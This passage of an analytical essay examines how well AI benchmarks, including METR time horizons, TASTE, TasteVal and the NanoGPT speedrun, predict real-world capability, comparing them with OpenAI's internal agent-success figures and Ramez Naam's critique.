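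Other tests of research judgement give mixed results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discuss their disagreements, and revise their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the preferences were strong. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so Fable 5 was clearly worse than the human figure and only slightly better than chance.

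Sherburn (2026) found the opposite result for a different kind of judgement. *TasteVal* measures how well models design experiments for a given research problem. The model under test plans each experiment, a fixed second model writes the code and reports the results, and the first model decides what to try next. This continues until they have used 40 hours on an H100 chip or 120 hours have passed. The suite has eight tasks. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt is the human baseline.

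Claude Opus 5.5 beat that baseline, reaching the experts' scores with 2.3 times less computing, although the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The contrast with *TASTE* is easier to understand if judgement covers several skills. In TasteVal, the model learns from each experiment whether its last idea worked, and the final result gets a numerical score, neither of which is available when judging a proposal.

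TasteVal also shows how much the estimated growth depends on the measure. Measured by computing saved, the best models' advantage has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Using final scores from the same runs, Sherburn found no change of pace and a doubling time of 14.6 months. The two measures can diverge when extra computing raises an expert's score only slowly, because a small gain in score then equals a large saving in computing.

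### Success half the time

Marcus objects to METR's 50% standard because it does not address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. He accepts that METR's 80% series has the same general shape but notes that it is much lower. He also argues that people who thought Claude Mythos Preview had exhausted METR's suite in May 2026 were looking only at the 50% standard, since there was plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%.

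METR's estimates for four leading models show how far apart the two series can be.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at least 4 |

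The first two rows come from METR's original suite and the others from the larger one, and the figures for Opus 4.6 predate METR's correction in March. Opus 4.5 doubled the 50% record, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. By that measure of reliability, there was almost no progress that autumn, but the 80% horizon had risen about ninefold by the following spring. The 80% series therefore supports Marcus's view of how reliable models are, but not the idea that reliability has not improved.

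Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon much further. The next table extends METR's curve from a 50% horizon of 40 hours, using the curve's average slope of β = 0.6. The last column shows how long the best systems would take to go from 50% success on tasks of a given length to the higher rate, if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months and the slope stayed the same.

| Success rate | Horizon | Delay after reaching 50% |
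|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 hours | 8 months |
| 95% | 80 minutes | 18 months |
| 99% | 12 minutes | 28 months |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and METR's suite could hardly confirm them. If 2% of the tasks at every length were faulty, no system would appear to reach 99%.

How much reliability matters depends on the cost of checking. Suppose that a person needs *T* hours for a task, checking an AI's attempt takes *c* hours, and the AI succeeds with probability *p*. If the person redoes every failed task, the expected human time is c + (1 − p) · T, which is less than *T* when

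c < p · T.

If an AI succeeds at a four-hour task half the time, using it saves time on average when checking its output takes less than two hours. At an 80% success rate, the limit rises to 3.2 hours. A researcher who can test a program in ten minutes therefore gains a lot from a system that fails half the time, but a company that sends the output to customers without checking it can't use that system.

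### The best case and the usual case

Few users have the strongest model at its most favourable settings and a large budget to run it. OpenAI reports that even among its own researchers, one at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, almost ten times the median.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, stresses that companies have unreleased models more powerful than those the public can use. Public results can therefore overstate what an ordinary user gets and understate what a company can already do.

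The usual reply is that the best case becomes typical as prices fall and cheaper models catch up. The earlier comparison supports this for scores, since open-weight models have recently lagged closed ones by four to seven months at release. But lags in test scores don't show how soon people change the way they work. Researchers at AI companies come closest to the best case in practice, because they have strong models, large budgets and the skill to use them. If systems do much worse on these researchers' work than on test suites, poor access is unlikely to be the reason.

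### OpenAI's figures from its own research

OpenAI estimates how often AI agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

These numbers come from tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, not from a fixed suite. Each task's length is an estimate of how long a person would have needed, and a success is a task that the agent finished without human help. OpenAI's earlier report, from September, instead measured how often people had to step in, which was on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

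Success varied widely by type of work. iXBT reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and on 72% of technical questions. Their success rate was 35% for launching training runs, 29% for building environments to train and test models, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. For broader categories of work between August and October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

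This variation matters because the mix of tasks can change. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing what they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the work, overall success rises from 30% to 47% although the agents are no better at either kind of task. The success rate can also understate the improvement if researchers delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents.

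METR's formula can turn OpenAI's percentages into rough time horizons. The calculation below uses the geometric mean of each range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fits the curve through the two points.

| | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 min | 13 min |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 133 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon grew by only about a third, because the curve became flatter. Success on the longer tasks rose faster than it would have under a steady shift of the March curve.

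The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the success rates because they fall well below the task lengths in either range. October's 80% horizon would be 25 minutes if the rates had been 47% and 34%, but 9 minutes if they had been 45% and 36%.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses company data to argue that benchmark curves badly exaggerate what AI can do. He reports that systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. He writes that the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would predict the same success rate on tasks 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

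Multiplying back gives predictions of about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google, close to the 7 to 10 hours that METR's November results imply at 80%. The large gap therefore doesn't depend on Naam's conversion from ECI points.

Naam's 16-minute figure already includes an adjustment in the AI's favour. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the tools that agents use can fail. If a share *u* of the tasks can't be completed for these reasons, an overall success rate of *s* becomes *s*/(1 − *u*) on the remaining tasks. The table applies this adjustment to the unadjusted October estimate above.

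| Share of hopeless tasks | 2–4 hours | 4–8 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 min |
| 10% | 51% | 39% | 3.0 hours | 26 min |
| 20% | 58% | 44% | 4.1 hours | 44 min |

The unadjusted result is fragile, so it matches Naam's adjusted one partly by luck. Even if a fifth of the tasks were hopeless, the 80% horizon would be about a twelfth of the 8.8 hours that the benchmarks predict, so this adjustment can't close the gap.

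Differences in how the two sources measure human time can explain much more of the gap. METR's times are for people new to a task. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know their own code, a task listed at 16 minutes might take an outsider hours. Naam puts the difference at up to tenfold, which would reduce the gaps to factors of about 3 at OpenAI and 4 at Google. METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers found a difference of 5 to 18 times, which would leave gaps of about 7 and 8 at the low end and about 2 at the high end.

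Using an 80% standard also makes the gap look larger. At 50%, the unadjusted horizon at OpenAI is 2.2 hours, compared with roughly 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra on METR's suite, an 18-fold gap. A tenfold difference in human times would explain most of it.

Naam acknowledges that METR knew about this difference in human times. He also credits the AI 2027 forecasters with warning that benchmark times and real ones could differ greatly, although he puts their original scenario more than 100 times above the real figures. The more important disagreement is about growth. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real-world horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach today's benchmark level in a year and a half.

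Naam argues that these horizons are growing much more slowly. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far less between June and October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict, so the gap is widening. The rough estimates above are consistent with his claim at 80%. Over seven months, METR's trend would multiply the horizon by 3.8, but the estimate for OpenAI grew only 1.3-fold. At 50%, it grew 2.6-fold, which is closer to METR's trend but still slower. Seven months of data with a changing mix of tasks are too little to show which pattern will last. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't show growth.

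Forecasters who expect rapid progress rely on other evidence from inside the companies, such as the roughly twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. That speed-up is consistent with Naam's figures. Agents can save researchers a lot of time without reaching 80% on long tasks, because the researchers can check the results and discard the failures.

OpenAI's research staff say their agents are valuable. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, according to Infobae. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median answer was to give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its members, to keep their agents for three months. These are opinions about hypothetical trades, but they suggest that agents are useful for more than 16-minute jobs.

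### Evidence that would strengthen the inference

Fresh tasks are the best protection against leaks. If someone writes them after a model's training has ended and keeps them private, the model can't have memorised the answers. A large drop from the old tasks to new ones of equal difficulty would show that the old score was inflated. New tasks are expensive when they are long. Lee notes that METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Three attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost at least $720,000, and METR would also have to find enough people with a month to spare.

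The estimates are unstable because there are too few long tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

Rising scores on two suites are most useful as evidence of wider ability when different people built the suites, in different formats, and developers have not trained for either. If scores rise together on two collections of programming puzzles, the second adds little evidence to the first. It would be more convincing if models that set records on METR's software tasks also improved at judging research proposals on *TASTE*, which uses human preferences instead of automatic tests. A suite that appears after a model's release is especially useful because the developer could not have prepared for it, which is why the very low first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were informative.

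Some tests come closer to real work while keeping a fixed goal. METR (2026) argues that the problems in AI research benchmarks often don't reflect work at the leading companies, and proposes measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI is the cheaper choice below that budget and the person is cheaper above it. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took a person about 16 hours and cost about $2,500.

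Six models then tried to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so people were still cheaper for larger improvements. The human costs are very uncertain, and the contest is only one task, but the models had to improve on work that skilled people had already tried hard to perfect.

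Field measurements are the most direct test of whether a rising best score reflects ability outside the tasks, but they are difficult to run. In a controlled study, researchers randomly decide which tasks people may use AI for and compare how long the tasks take. METR found that this had become harder by February 2026, partly because people expected AI to speed up some of their work, which affected which tasks they brought to the study. Many developers also run several agents at once, so nobody can say how long any one task took. Counting output is easier but less informative, since more code and more experiments don't necessarily mean faster research.

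OpenAI could find out with fairly little effort how much of the rise it reported came from better agents and how much from a change in the tasks. It could draw a random sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March, restore the code as it stood then, and give the same tasks to October's agents. If they completed 40% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, compared with 23% in March, better agents would account for 17 points of the reported 23-point rise, and a change in the tasks would account for the other 6.
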